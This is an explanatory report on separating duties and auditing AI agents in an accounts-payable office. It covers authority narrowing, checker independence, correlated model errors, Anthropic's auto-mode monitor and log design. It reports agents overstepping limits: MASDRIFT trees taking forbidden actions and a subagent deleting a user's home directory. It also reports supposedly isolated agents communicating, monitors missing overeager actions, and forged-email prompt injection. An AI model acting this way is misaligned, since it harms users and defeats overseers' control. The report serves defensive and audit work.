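A company that controls its own agents can make the question easier by limiting how authority spreads. If a new agent can never receive more authority than its creator holds, and nobody else can add to that authority, then no chain of new agents can end in one with more authority than the first. The company then only has to check the authority granted to the first agent.

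### L3M's proofs

*L3M* applies this restriction and proves parts of it by machine. Its developers at Amazon wrote it in Lean, a language for both programs and mathematical proofs, and a change that breaks a proved property stops the software from building. A tool needs a token to touch anything outside itself, such as a file or a website, and each token states what it covers. The proofs concern individual checks in the code that runs, and each leaves something open:

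| What L3M proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| A file tool cannot name a path that leads out of the agent's folders | Links from one folder to another, which the software checks at run time |
| A new agent's grant never exceeds its parent's, and no agent can issue a grant to itself | Grants that a person changes later |
| An agent starts with tokens only for the authority in its grant | Whether anyone can forge a token, which a check during the build prevents without a proof |
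| A tool that an agent writes for itself directly uses only approved components | Whether the surrounding software, which L3M trusts, handles the tool correctly |
| Under the default settings, every action that L3M can neither undo nor limit in advance goes to review | Whether the reviewer makes the right decision |
| L3M can restore an edited file | Whether Git, which stores the old version, returns the same data |

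Writing the proofs required stating the limits on an agent's access precisely. An agent can exceed the recorded grant of the first agent in its tree, because each new agent also gets access to its parent's own branches of the code, which the parent's grant does not list. The theorem allows for these branches.

L3M has no theorem about a whole session. Its developers argue that the separate checks together make the system secure, but they have not proved it. They also have to trust the Lean compiler, the Linux kernel, a few small files of C code and several other programs. Trusting these is reasonable, but an attacker who compromised one of them could breach the system even if every proof were correct.

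The bigger limitation is that narrowing authority does not separate duties. If a person gives the first agent both V and P, that agent can pass both to an agent it creates, and every theorem still holds. *L3M* acknowledges that someone can grant one agent both private source code and unrestricted network access, and that the software will not reject the grant. An office that used L3M would still have to check its grants against a conflict table.

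L3M can also limit how much an untrusted document influences an agent. The agent runs a program that shows the document to a temporary helper with no access to the agent's files or the network. The program asks the helper a question and accepts only "yes", "no" or "unclear". In accounts payable, the question might be whether an email announces a new bank account. An injected instruction could make the helper answer wrongly, but it could not pass an account number to the agent, because one of three answers carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of information. This limit holds only if the main agent does not read the email itself and the timing and failures of the call reveal nothing more.

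### Resources that an agent acquires

Narrowing controls only the authority that agents pass to each other. An agent may also gain authority from outside by renting a server, opening an account or obtaining a key, and the new resource may be able to do things that no existing grant covers.

In *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) describe an agent whose task allows it to spend $20 on an isolated, read-only computing instance. The agent orders the right product at the right price, and the payment, order and delivery receipt are all valid. But the provider returns an administrator credential that also gives access to outside networks. Checking the transaction would not reveal the problem, because the same records could accompany a harmless delivery.

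Money is also a poor measure of authority. If a task is limited to one active worker, an agent could use four aliases to enrol four free workers without spending anything. If it buys a service and gets a refund, its budget is restored, but the credential for the service may still work.

Zhu and Wang also show why checking resources individually is not enough. Suppose a rule lets an agent hold permission to read sensitive data or permission to publish externally, but not both. Each permission is on the approved list, so a check that looks up one at a time will accept both. To detect the violation, the software must consider the new permission together with everything the agent already holds. In accounts payable, V and P are each proper for some agent, but whether agent 1 may acquire P depends on whether it already has V.

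Zhu and Wang propose that an acquired resource should pass through six stages:

1. The agent proposes the acquisition.
2. The system reserves the money or other resources it will use.
3. The system sends the request to the provider.
4. The result goes into quarantine, where the agent cannot use it.
5. The system asks the provider what the result can actually do.
6. The system adds the result to the graph of everything already active, tests the rules, and activates it only if they still hold.

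The rules apply jointly to grants that share an issuer, controller and policy version, so an agent cannot reset a limit by obtaining a second grant. Zhu and Wang also require that removing a resource or narrowing a permission never break a rule. Conflict rules meet this requirement, because losing P cannot make an agent violate V–P. The office therefore has to repeat the check when an agent gains access but not when it loses access.

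In tests by its two authors, the design accepted all 20 harmless sequences and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. They also connected it to software that starts containers, which are isolated environments for running programs. Both harmless cases finished, and none of the 16 unsafe cases led to an unauthorised start. Both authors work at the company Accentrust, and the tests were small and prepared, so they show that the mechanism works on known cases but give little evidence about unexpected ones.

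The proofs cover eight safety properties and depend on eleven assumptions. The two most demanding assumptions are probably that every acquisition and later use of a resource passes through the system, and that the provider's information shows everything the resource can do. If any of that information is missing, the system must assume the worst or refuse. Zhu and Wang audited 32 units of information from five sources and found that none alone contained everything the activation decision needed. A company that followed the design strictly might therefore have to refuse many useful resources until providers describe them better.

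### A correct proof about an incomplete map

A proof about an entitlement map can be valid even if the map omits the permission that matters. A map of only the permissions PocketOS deliberately granted would have left out the agent's ability to read a particular file. Software checking that map would have correctly reported that no route in it led to the database.

An arrow can also be missing because the map lists a tool as read-only when it can write, or because nobody updated the map after connecting a new application.

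A missing arrow can hide a violation but cannot create a false one, as with the routes that Chen and colleagues may have missed. If the software reports that agent 1 can reach P, someone can check this by trying the route on a copy of the systems. If it reports no violations, there is no route to try, so the office has to ask how thoroughly it collected the grants.

Logs can expose some gaps in the map. If the bank's records show that agent 1 caused a payment that is impossible according to the map, the map is missing an arrow. But an unused token leaves no log entry, so the office also has to search the places an agent can read, including disks, configuration files and old messages, for credentials that nobody meant to give it.

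## When do two agents count as two independent parties?

Even a complete entitlement map can overstate how well an office has separated its duties, because each name on it counts as a separate party. In the office's original map, agent 1 enters invoices and agent 2 approves them, which satisfies the I–A rule. But if both agents run on the same model and answer to the same administrator, agent 2's approval may be a very weak check on agent 1's work.

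The case for using agent 2 as a checker has three premises:

1. The agents fail separately, so a mistake or forged email that gets past agent 1 will probably not get past agent 2.
2. Neither agent controls the other. For example, agent 1 cannot change agent 2's rules, switch it off or go around it.
3. Neither agent can pass its work off as the other's, so an approval in agent 2's name really came from agent 2.

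If all three are true, a false invoice needs two failures to get through instead of one. Anything the agents share can undermine a premise:

| What they share | What can go wrong | What is no longer true |
|---|---|---|
| A model | Both misread the same blurred figure | They fail separately |
| An administrator | She, or a thief with her password, tells agent 2 to approve everything | Nobody controls both |
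| A credential | Agent 1 signs in as agent 2 and approves its own entry | Neither can pose as the other |
| An input | One forged bill deceives both | They fail separately |

The shared credential is the easiest to fix. The office gives each agent its own key and stores it where the other agent can't read it. A shared input takes more work. If agent 2 sees only the record that agent 1 typed, it can check the arithmetic but not whether the goods arrived. It needs records that agent 1 can't write to, such as the purchase order and the warehouse's delivery record.

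### Trust domains

A trust domain is a set of components that count as one party because the same people administer them, update them or hold their keys, or because one attacker could compromise them together. This follows the definition in *Who Can Make the Action Happen?*, an unreviewed preprint from August 2026 by three employees of a security company. Two programs can belong to different domains even on the same computer, if different people control their code, keys and updates, and they belong to the same domain even on different continents if one administrator can rewrite both.

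Whether two agents count as independent parties depends on the threat. Two agents with the same administrator count as one party if the threat is a dishonest administrator, but they might count as two against a forged email, provided they read different material and don't make the same mistakes.

The preprint compares two versions of a system in which an AI agent transfers money. Both have the same four components: the agent, a policy service, an interface that accepts or refuses requests, and a connection to the ledger.

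| Version | What domain A controls | What domain B controls | Smallest group that can make the transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared control | All four components, with their keys and updates | Nothing | {A} |
| Independent final step | The agent and the policy service | The final check and the posting to the ledger, with their rules and updates | {A, B} |

In the independent version, A can propose and authorise a transfer but cannot post it. B can post transfers but has no valid request of its own to act on. Both versions have four components, so counting components would not distinguish them.

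Under the preprint's test, a final check is independent of domain A only if A alone cannot change the check's rule, supply everything it needs to approve, disable it, or bypass it. An office could easily overlook the supply of inputs. Suppose nobody in domain A can alter or disable agent 2, but agent 2 approves any invoice whose form is complete. Agent 1 fills in the form, so it effectively makes both decisions. The preprint's example of a secure signing device that accepts whatever approvals its client sends has the same problem. Separate hardware does not make the device's decision independent unless the device also requires something that only its own domain can provide.

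A payment rule might require approval from two of three people. If one identity service can reset all three people's credentials, whoever controls that service can supply both approvals.

These examples are paper exercises and don't test working systems. The framework also doesn't establish whether separate domains fail independently. Even if two companies with different staff and keys each ran one of the agents, both agents could misread the same bill.

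### How often do different models make the same mistake?

Suppose each agent gets 1% of invoices wrong. If their errors are independent, both get the same invoice wrong once in 10,000. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the chance is

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*) = 0.0001 + 0.5 × 0.0099 = 0.00505,

or about once in 200, which is fifty times as often.

Studies, mostly using exam questions, have found a lot of overlap between models' errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On another set of questions, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

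Buying agent 2 from a different company helps only a little. In the same study, models from the same developer agreed more often when both were wrong, by 2.2 percentage points on one set of questions and 6.6 on the other, after adjusting for accuracy and other features. More accurate models also shared more errors, even across companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two models.

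Random choice is a weak baseline for shared errors, because some wrong answers tempt almost everyone. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, therefore based their baseline on how often other models chose the same wrong answers. They estimated the similarity of two models by how well a compression program could shorten one model's text using patterns from the other's. Among 38 models, agreement above the baseline averaged 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar, on a scale where 1 is the maximum possible. Choosing dissimilar models might therefore halve the excess agreement but would not remove it. The models worked without tools or special instructions, so two agents with different set-ups could differ more than these figures suggest.

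Adding more models and taking a vote may not help either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. A rule that holds a payment whenever any checker objects would stop a bad payment that only one checker caught, which a majority vote would let through. But with 15 checkers, the rule would also hold many good payments.

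An office could instead ask agent 2 how confident it is, but the answer may not reveal a shared mistake. In a small exploratory comparison in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), four models from OpenAI and Anthropic all got six of 46 difficult science questions wrong, and when models from both companies chose the same wrong answer, their confidence was usually high.

### Do models favour their own work?

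An easy way to set up agent 2 is to run agent 1's model in a new session, without telling it where the invoice record came from. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested a similar arrangement on medical questions about images. Six models judged the same wrong answers, each in a fresh context and without knowing which model had written them. The researchers adjusted for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each model's errors were. The odds that a checker accepted a wrong answer were still 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own. For example, a checker that accepted 20% of another model's errors would accept 37% to 68% of its own.

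Hiding the author's name therefore isn't enough. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which also concerns medical answers, found that hiding the name removed only about 8% of the bias. A model can probably prefer its own answer without recognising it, because it rates highly the kind of answer it would have produced.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models tended to accept incorrect solutions from themselves and from other models in their family. Strong reasoning models gained the most from a checker in another family, but the gain was smaller when the checker's answers were more like their own.

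Not every model shows this bias. In *Play Favorites* (2025), GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to their own families, but Llama and Mistral judges did not. *UDA* (2025) reports bias ranging from −38% to +90% on one benchmark, so some models rated their own answers lower than other judges did. In a simple comparison, better answers can also look like favouritism, a problem discussed in *Who Judges Matters* (2026). *Verification Mirage* avoids this problem because every answer in its comparison was wrong. That also makes it the best guide here, since agent 2's job is to reject wrong entries, not to rank good ones.

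A model from another family is a sensible default for agent 2, but the office still has to test it. The office should collect real errors made by agent 1, run them through agent 2 and count how many it catches. A high score on invoices in general proves little if agent 2 misses the ones that agent 1 gets wrong.

### What gets lost when one agent briefs another

An agent that receives its task from another agent may never see what the user originally allowed. *MASDRIFT* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this leads to forbidden actions, using a benchmark of 600 simulated office tasks with no attacker. In each task, the user asks for some work and reserves certain actions for later approval, and the agents have tools for both the work and the reserved actions.

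Xu and colleagues compared a single agent, networks of two, four or eight peers, and trees in which one to three levels of supervisors direct the workers. Versions of one network and one tree with specialised roles brought the total to nine arrangements. Averaged over five models, the main results were:

| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Tasks with a forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 85.1% | 0.4% |
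| Peer networks | 86.1% | 0.7% |
| One level of supervisors | 93.9% | 2.7% |
| Two levels | 98.1% | 11.7% |
| Three levels | 98.6% | 19.8% |

When a tree of agents lost a user's limit, the loss occurred at the first hand-off more than 70% of the time, even though every supervisor had to brief its workers under set headings that included the user's authorisation boundary.

The gap between trees and peer networks may come partly from the prompts. Xu and colleagues told workers under a supervisor to finish the whole job and use all relevant tools, but gave peers no such instruction. The rise from 2.7% to 19.8% with tree depth is better evidence because the prompts were much the same at every depth, although deeper trees also involved more hand-offs and tool calls.

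The worst results came from a mixed team in which GPT-5.6 Sol supervised the smaller GPT-5.4 Nano. Across the supervised arrangements, this team took forbidden actions in 24.9% of tasks, compared with 1.0% when every agent ran on Sol and 9.4% when every agent ran on Nano. Sol often left out the user's limit when it restated a task. Sol workers rarely overstepped even when the limit was missing, but Nano workers did. Using different models can therefore do harm when one agent instructs another, although it can help when one agent checks another's work.

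Xu and colleagues also describe a real case from July 2026. A user asked a Codex agent running Sol to clean up one project folder, and a subagent deleted most of the user's home directory. OpenAI traced the deletion to an agent with full access to the file system, which the request had not authorised.

#### A policy for vendor payments

One task in the benchmark is close to accounts payable. The user asks the agents to check pending vendor payments against purchase orders and delivery records, flag anomalies and prepare a batch, but to pay nothing before the user approves. A separate model read only this request and the descriptions of the tools, then wrote a policy covering every tool:

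| When the agents may use it | Tools |
|---|---|
| Now | Read the payment queue, purchase orders and delivery records; check for anomalies; draft the batch; ask the user |
| After the user approves | Issue payments; email confirmations to vendors; mark payments as processing; post to the general ledger |
| Never in this task | Search the policy manual; read team announcements |

Xu and colleagues tried two ways of enforcing such policies. The first kept the policy outside the team and checked every call against it. This reduced forbidden actions with every set of models, blocked at most 3.5% of the necessary calls and lowered completion by 1.6 percentage points overall. The second passed the policy from agent to agent, and each could narrow it but not widen it. This stopped every forbidden action, but agents narrowed the policy so much that it blocked up to 54.5% of the necessary calls and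 cut completion by up to 36.3 points. In both tests, the software approved every request for confirmation and did not count the resulting action as a violation, so the results don't show what a real approver would have allowed.

Agent 2 should therefore read the manager's original instructions, not agent 1's account of them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a check with a similar purpose. Auto mode reviews a coding agent's actions in place of the user. It also reviews each task before the agent delegates it to a subagent, because the subagent receives the main agent's instruction as a user message, which would make any task in it look authorised.

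Agents may also be able to communicate in ways nobody planned. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another.

### Is a human checker more independent?

A human reviewer does not share a model with agent 1, but she may stop checking. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that its users accept 93% of permission prompts. Its later experiment with paid testers is clearer evidence of the risk, because they caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on.

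People push back when a decision seems worth their attention. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans its coding agent proposed, but only 3% of individual permission requests. The office should therefore ask its manager to approve whole batches rather than separate steps.

The experiment with paid testers also shows whether people and software miss the same things, because Anthropic ran auto mode on the same commands. The published totals give this breakdown:

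| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Software allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If people had missed dangerous commands independently of the software, they would have refused about 16 of the 116 that the software allowed. They refused only 6. Some commands probably looked harmless to both. Adding the person to the software would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

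Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and the two groups may have been doing different work.

The testers were working on other people's code and had nothing of their own at stake. The department manager is better placed because she may know that nobody ordered forty office chairs, a fact that appears in no document agent 1 has read. She loses this advantage if the approval screen shows only a total and a button, so it should also show the supplier, the goods and the original bill when she approves a batch.

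### When does an imperfect second check help?

A checker can be useful without being fully independent. In the earlier calculation, the two agents with correlated errors both failed on about 0.5% of invoices, half the error rate of one agent alone. If agent 1 makes 100 errors in 10,000 invoices, agent 2 catches about 50 of them.

In the version of Anthropic's auto mode described in March, for example, a checker running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the actions of other Claude models, so both came from the same family. Even so, the checker missed only about nine of the 52 overeager actions in Anthropic's test. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. A request to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), for instance, does not authorise an agent to overwrite the project's history.

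Anthropic made this checker more independent, without changing its model, by withholding the agent's explanations and tool outputs. The checker still sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The agent therefore cannot argue for an action, and a forged document in a tool output cannot reach the checker directly. The checker performed worse on the overeager actions when Anthropic included the explanations and tool outputs.

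The checker also works better when it has facts about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. Anthropic added more of this information after Apollo Research, a company that tests AI safety, found attacks that the checker missed. On a new set of attacks, the improved checker caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. For agent 2, access to the delivery record may similarly matter more than the choice of model.

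To reduce risk, a second check should only be able to refuse, because a checker that can also send payments itself would duplicate authority instead of dividing it. It also must not displace a better check. Suppose the manager catches 80 of agent 1's 100 errors, leaving 20. If agent 2 catches half and the manager then relaxes and catches only 40% of the rest, 30 get through, more than with no second agent. Anthropic similarly considers auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had turned approvals off, but arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviews every action carefully.

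Agent 2 also needs a limit on repeated attempts. If it has an independent 10% chance of missing each forged invoice, a thief who is cut off after three refusals has a 27% chance of getting one through. If the cutoff is twenty refusals, the chance is 88%. Auto mode stops and asks a person after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. An accounts-payable office could set a limit much lower than twenty, since real suppliers rarely need to resubmit the same bill that often.

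False alarms also matter. Auto mode runs a fast filter, then more carefully examines whatever the filter flags. The filter alone missed 6.6% of the overeager actions but would have blocked 850 of 10,000 ordinary ones. Adding the second step cut the number of ordinary actions blocked to about 40 but raised the share of overeager actions missed to 17%. Sending 850 alarms to a person would make the review so repetitive that people stop paying attention.

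Even a good checker can fail, so a system also needs limits on the damage a failure can do. *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Anthropic's announcement of the feature, recommends using it in isolated environments because it may still allow some risky actions. In accounts payable, a cap on each payment and a delay before the first payment to a new account would also limit the damage.

The office can let agent 2 refuse invoices from its first day, since a wrong refusal usually causes only a delay. It should not let agent 2's approval replace the manager's until someone other than agent 1's administrator controls agent 2 and agent 2 has caught most of a sample of agent 1's real errors.

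## How are agents' entitlements audited, and what evidence is needed?

An auditor wants to know whether a control is well designed, meaning that it would prevent or catch the problem if everyone followed it, and whether it worked that way throughout the period. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for auditing companies listed in the United States. Its *AS 2201 ARM Amendment* requires the auditor's report to state that the audit included testing both the design and the operation of internal control.

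Suppose the accounts-payable office now runs three agents. Agent 1 enters invoices and maintains vendor records, agent 2 checks each invoice before the department manager approves it, and agent 3 requests payments. The treasury clerk confirms each request with a one-time code, and the executor makes the payment.

The clerk's approval is a badly designed control if her codes go to a mailbox that agent 3 can read, even if the log shows an approval for all 10,000 of the year's payments. If the codes go to her phone, but an administrator turned off the approval requirement for three days in March to clear a backlog, the control is well designed but did not operate on those days.

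The opinion described in PCAOB's *AS 2201* concerns internal control at year-end, so the company that turned the gate back on in March may still get a clean opinion. But an auditor who wants to rely on the gate when checking the year's payments also needs to know what happened while it was off.

### Finding the agents and their owners

An audit starts with a list of agents. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026) calls for an inventory in which each use of AI has a named owner who has the authority to change the system and answers for its results. COSO is a private body sponsored by five accounting and auditing associations, and many US companies use its general framework to assess their controls under Sarbanes-Oxley.

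COSO's sample entry is for an accounts payable tool that extracts data from invoices. It lists the tool's owner, purpose, data source, model, type of hosting and importance. An auditor of entitlements would also need to know which credentials and tools the agent has, and who can change its instructions.

The inventory may be incomplete. COSO recommends regular scans or surveys to find "shadow AI", which staff use without approval. The Center for Audit Quality (2026) also warns of "invisible AI" inside ordinary accounting and purchasing software. An auditor can look for missing agents by listing every credential used to access or change vendor records, invoices or payments during the year, then asking the office to explain any that aren't in the inventory.

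The auditor should also speak to some of the agents' owners. If an owner left in June, or has never heard of the agent, nobody has been reviewing its access.

### From entitlements to conflicts

The auditor next extracts the entitlements from each system. She should run the query herself or watch someone run it, because an administrator who prepares a spreadsheet can leave out a row. She also needs the history of grants and removals, since a list printed on 31 December won't show that agent 1 held entitlement P for a week in March.

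A software vendor may hold some of the evidence. Companies that use a vendor's accounting system often rely on a SOC 1 report, in which the vendor's auditor assesses controls that affect customers' financial reporting. KPMG's *Agentic AI workflows in financial reporting* (2026) warns that a standard SOC 1 report may not cover the risks of agents built into the system, and that AI certifications generally don't cover them either. KPMG sells audits and advice, so it gains if clients want more assurance, but a client can easily test the warning by checking whether the vendor's report mentions agents.

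The auditor then works out effective permissions, which software can do, and compares them with the conflict table. She must do this across all the systems together. In *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap*, an article for the audit firm PwC, Acciarri and Sullivan (2026) describe a technology company whose agents worked in four separate systems. One agent closed sales, another recorded the revenue, a third bought outside services to fulfil the contracts, and a fourth updated sales commissions. No agent had conflicting access, and the agents passed every access review. After nine months, an internal audit found 87 sales on which the commission exceeded the profit margin.

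PwC does not name the company, so outsiders cannot check the story, and PwC sells help with such problems. Acciarri and Sullivan recommend evaluating separation of duties across the whole chain of agents. That is sensible, but it would have caught the problem only if someone had already listed this combination as a conflict. The company found the losses by comparing commissions with margins, so an audit should test results as well as permissions.

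COSO would add a conflict to the office's table: whoever can configure an AI system should not also approve or review its output. If the department manager can edit agent 2's instructions, she could tell it to stop flagging bills from one supplier, then approve those bills herself.

### Testing transactions from the bank back to the request

The auditor should choose her sample from the bank's records, because a sample from the company's log cannot include a payment that the log missed. For the $8,200 paid to Hargreaves, she would check that:

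1. the bank and the executor recorded the same amount, account and date
2. the treasury clerk approved exactly this payment, and nobody had already used her approval
3. the gate applied the rules in force that day
4. agent 3 made the request as part of a task that someone was entitled to give it
5. the manager approved invoice 4471, and agent 1's entry matches the original bill
6. the goods arrived, and someone independently verified any recent change to Hargreaves's account number

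Acciarri and Sullivan suggest a similar exercise, in which a company tries to reconstruct a randomly chosen transaction across every system involved. This is much easier if all the systems record the same identifier for the transaction. Otherwise someone has to match the fragments from each system by date and amount.

Even the bank statement needs checking if the company supplies it as a file, because an employee could have edited the file. PCAOB (2025) issued a policy statement on how auditors should evaluate outside information that they receive through the company in electronic form. An auditor can also get the bank statement directly from the bank.

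The number of payments to test depends on what performs the control. The gate is an ordinary program that treats identical requests identically until someone changes it, so the auditor can test each rule once and then confirm that nobody altered the program or its rules. Agent 2 runs on a language model and may treat two similar bills differently. If it skips a required check on 5% of bills, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of those bills (1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95). If it skips the check on 0.1% of bills, the chance is about 6%.

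Changing an agent's model makes the sample less informative. If the office replaced agent 2's model in July, the 60 bills cover two different checkers. With 30 bills from each, the chance of finding at least one failure by a given checker that fails 5% of the time is about 79%.

Some checks don't need a sample. Software can match every payment in the year to an approval, which leaves the auditor more time to check things like whether the goods arrived.

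COSO asks for stronger evidence when management relies on AI as part of a control over financial reporting. The department manager relies on agent 2 if she approves a bill using only its output, but not if she repeats the check on all or a sample of the bills and records her review. If she relies on it, the office should keep the agent's prompt, configuration and model version, explain how the office chose its test samples, and show how it resolved exceptions.

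### Exceptions and compensating checks

Suppose two of the 60 payments in a sample lack the treasury clerk's approval. If a person had run the control, these might be isolated lapses. Software usually fails again under the same conditions, so the auditor should find out what they were. If both payments date from the three days when the gate was off, she should examine every payment from those days. Reporting that about 3% of the year's payments lacked approval would be misleading.

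She then asks whether another control would have caught a bad payment. The accountant's reconciliation might have caught it if he compares account numbers as well as amounts. The auditor has to test that too, because a signature on the reconciliation doesn't show which columns he compared.

COSO suggests that the definition of a control failure may need to change because generative AI's output varies. A company might set acceptable ranges for accuracy and other measures instead of a single pass or fail. Ranges suit agent 2's error rate but not the rule that the executor pays only with an approval, because a gate can enforce that rule every time.

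### What standards and regulators require

In its voluntary guidance, COSO asks companies to treat models, prompts and data connections as controlled settings, with restricted access, version histories and documented approvals. It also asks for documented tables of separation-of-duties conflicts, and warns that an agent that routes work between people can create new conflicts.

COSO wants a named person to oversee any process in which an agent carries out several steps on its own. It also wants staff to simulate routing changes before using them, get approval from more than one party, and record the expected route so that deviations are visible. In one of its examples, an agent that reconciles accounts posts an entry by itself only if its confidence exceeds a tested threshold and the entry breaks no policy. Changing the threshold requires several approvals, followed by a check of sample entries.

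COSO leaves ordinary separation of duties in accounting systems to earlier guidance, so it does not say which permissions one agent may combine. KPMG recommends treating agents as privileged users, with least-privilege access, traceable actions and a way for people to shut them down.

US audit regulators have published less. According to the PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities*, in November 2026 the board's staff were still planning guidance on how a company's use of AI in financial reporting affects its audit. The PCAOB calls the technology "super intelligence". Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances* (2025) reports that board member Christina Ho said the PCAOB was falling behind on technology. Accounting Today's *AICPA Auditing Standards Board plans future projects* reports that the AICPA board, another US standard-setter,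 is considering guidance on AI agents.

The Institute of Internal Auditors is one of COSO's sponsors. A search found no statements on agents' entitlements from the Institute itself or from banking and other financial supervisors, though some may exist. For now, auditors have to apply their general standards to agents.

### Replacing the quarterly access review

A quarterly review is likely to miss agents that exist only briefly. An agent that runs for one hour at a random time in a 90-day quarter has about a 1 in 2,160 chance of existing when the system produces the list for review. A longer-lived agent that gains an unneeded permission at a random time keeps it for 45 days on average before the next review. In that time, an agent that handles 200 invoices a week would process nearly 1,300.

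An agent can also change while its entitlements stay the same. If a vendor updates the model behind agent 2, the agent may start to accept bills that it used to flag, but the reviewer sees the same list of entitlements as last quarter. COSO wants companies to reassess such changes, including a vendor's, before they affect operations. Companies can do this for a vendor's changes only if the vendor gives notice or lets them keep the old version for a while.

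An expiry date ends a permission unless someone renews it, whereas an ordinary review leaves forgotten permissions in place. However, a payment run may fail because the owner forgot to renew the agent's access. Owners may also start renewing everything automatically, so the office should ask them to state which task still needs each permission.

Some changes should trigger a review immediately:

| Change | What to check |
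|---|---|
| New model version | Rerun the tests, including past errors that the agent should catch |
| New prompt | Who approved it, and whether it widens the agent's job |
| New or altered tool | Effective permissions, tested against the conflict table |
| New data source | Who outside the company can write to it |
| Owner leaves or changes jobs | Name a new owner or disable the agent |

The office can also remove permissions that an agent has not used for, say, 60 days. The agent should be able to request them again, since it might need some only for refunds or at year-end. However, an agent may not need every permission it uses. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, agents often chose powerful tools when weaker ones would have done the job, and a usage report would list those powerful tools as active.

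A yearly review is still worthwhile because some changes don't trigger a review, such as a project ending without anyone telling the administrator. KPMG also asks companies whether they periodically review agents' privileged access. Surveys by identity software vendors are weak evidence of how often companies do this, since the vendors choose the questions and benefit from alarming answers.

### What a log must show

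A useful record lets an auditor reconstruct one action without asking the agent about it. For the payment to Hargreaves, it might contain:

| Field | Example | What the auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Requesting person | Finance director, signed in as herself | She was entitled to ask for a payment run |
| Agent and version | Agent 3, with its model, prompt and tool versions | The office had tested this version |
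| Permission used | Submit payment requests, valid until 30 June | The grant was valid at the time |
| Approval | Treasury clerk, first use, with a hash of the request | She approved this payment, and only once |
| Exact action | Pay $8,200 to the account ending 3310 for invoice 4471 | The details match the invoice and vendor record |
| Result | Bank's reference number, or the error message | The payment succeeded, failed or remains uncertain |

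The log also needs to record when each step happened. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that ran existing agent logs through an automatic rule checker. The logs rarely included approvals and never included times. General rules caught most of the attacks but also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs, because the checker could not distinguish approved actions from unapproved ones.

COSO also recommends keeping prompts, outputs and system messages where the impact is significant. These may contain bank details or personal data, so the log can hold a short record with a hash, while a separate store with stricter access controls holds the full text.

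The software surrounding the model should write the audit record, because the model's own account of what it read or why it acted may be wrong. An auditor can use an agent's explanation to decide where to look, but still has to confirm it from other records.

### What chained hashes can and cannot prove

In the chained payment log, each record's hash depends on its content and on the hash before it:

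*hₙ* = H(record *n*, *hₙ₋₁*)

To hide a change to record 2, someone would have to recalculate its hash and every later one.

Someone who controls the whole log can rewrite the hash chain in seconds. Shah and Kathrotia exclude this case from their design. The usual defence is to send the latest hash somewhere the operator can't alter it, for example to the auditor every evening. The auditor can then detect whether someone has rewritten the chain or deleted its last records. However, the operator can still change records made since the previous evening without being detected.

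The chain cannot show that every action produced a record. If agent 3 pays through a forgotten token, the logging service writes nothing and the chain has no gap. A record can also fail to reach the log when several processes write at once, as happened in Jing's tests. Shah and Kathrotia note that, under their design, an attacker could also steer the agent towards a route that nobody logs or flood the log with events.

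To check that the log is complete, the auditor has to compare it with a source outside it. For payments, she can match every debit on the bank statement to a log entry. Reading data is harder to check because it doesn't show up on a bank statement. If an agent read the payroll through a route the log doesn't cover, the only trace may be in the payroll system's own access log, so the office should keep that log separately.

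### Following an agent over a long run

An agent that handles supplier queries may work for weeks. A log of its tool calls might show that it requested a payment on the 20th, but not that it did so because of an email it read on the 3rd.

Shah and Kathrotia propose recording each point where information moves, such as when an email enters the prompt, a long conversation is summarized, a note goes into memory, or a task passes to another agent. At each point, the software may let in unchecked text or lose something important. After an error, it may restore only part of an earlier state. In one study they cite, software that shortened conversations kept on average only 17% of the limits that users had set.

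Suppose the manager tells the agent on the 2nd not to pay Hargreaves until a credit note arrives:

1. On the 3rd, the agent reads a forged email that says the dispute is over.
2. The conversation gets too long, and the software replaces it with a summary that omits the manager's instruction.
3. The agent saves "Hargreaves dispute settled" to its memory.
4. On the 20th, in a new session, it reads the note and requests the payment.

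Each record lists the identifiers, hashes and sources of the inputs and outputs, so the auditor can start from the payment request and trace the note back to the email. She can also see that the summary left out the manager's instruction.

Shah and Kathrotia tested this on 240 simulated runs, half of them with a deliberate fault:

| What the log contained | Faulty runs detected | Sound runs flagged | Faulty step identified |
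|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| A standard trace of the agent's activity | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Transfers, with fixed checks only | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
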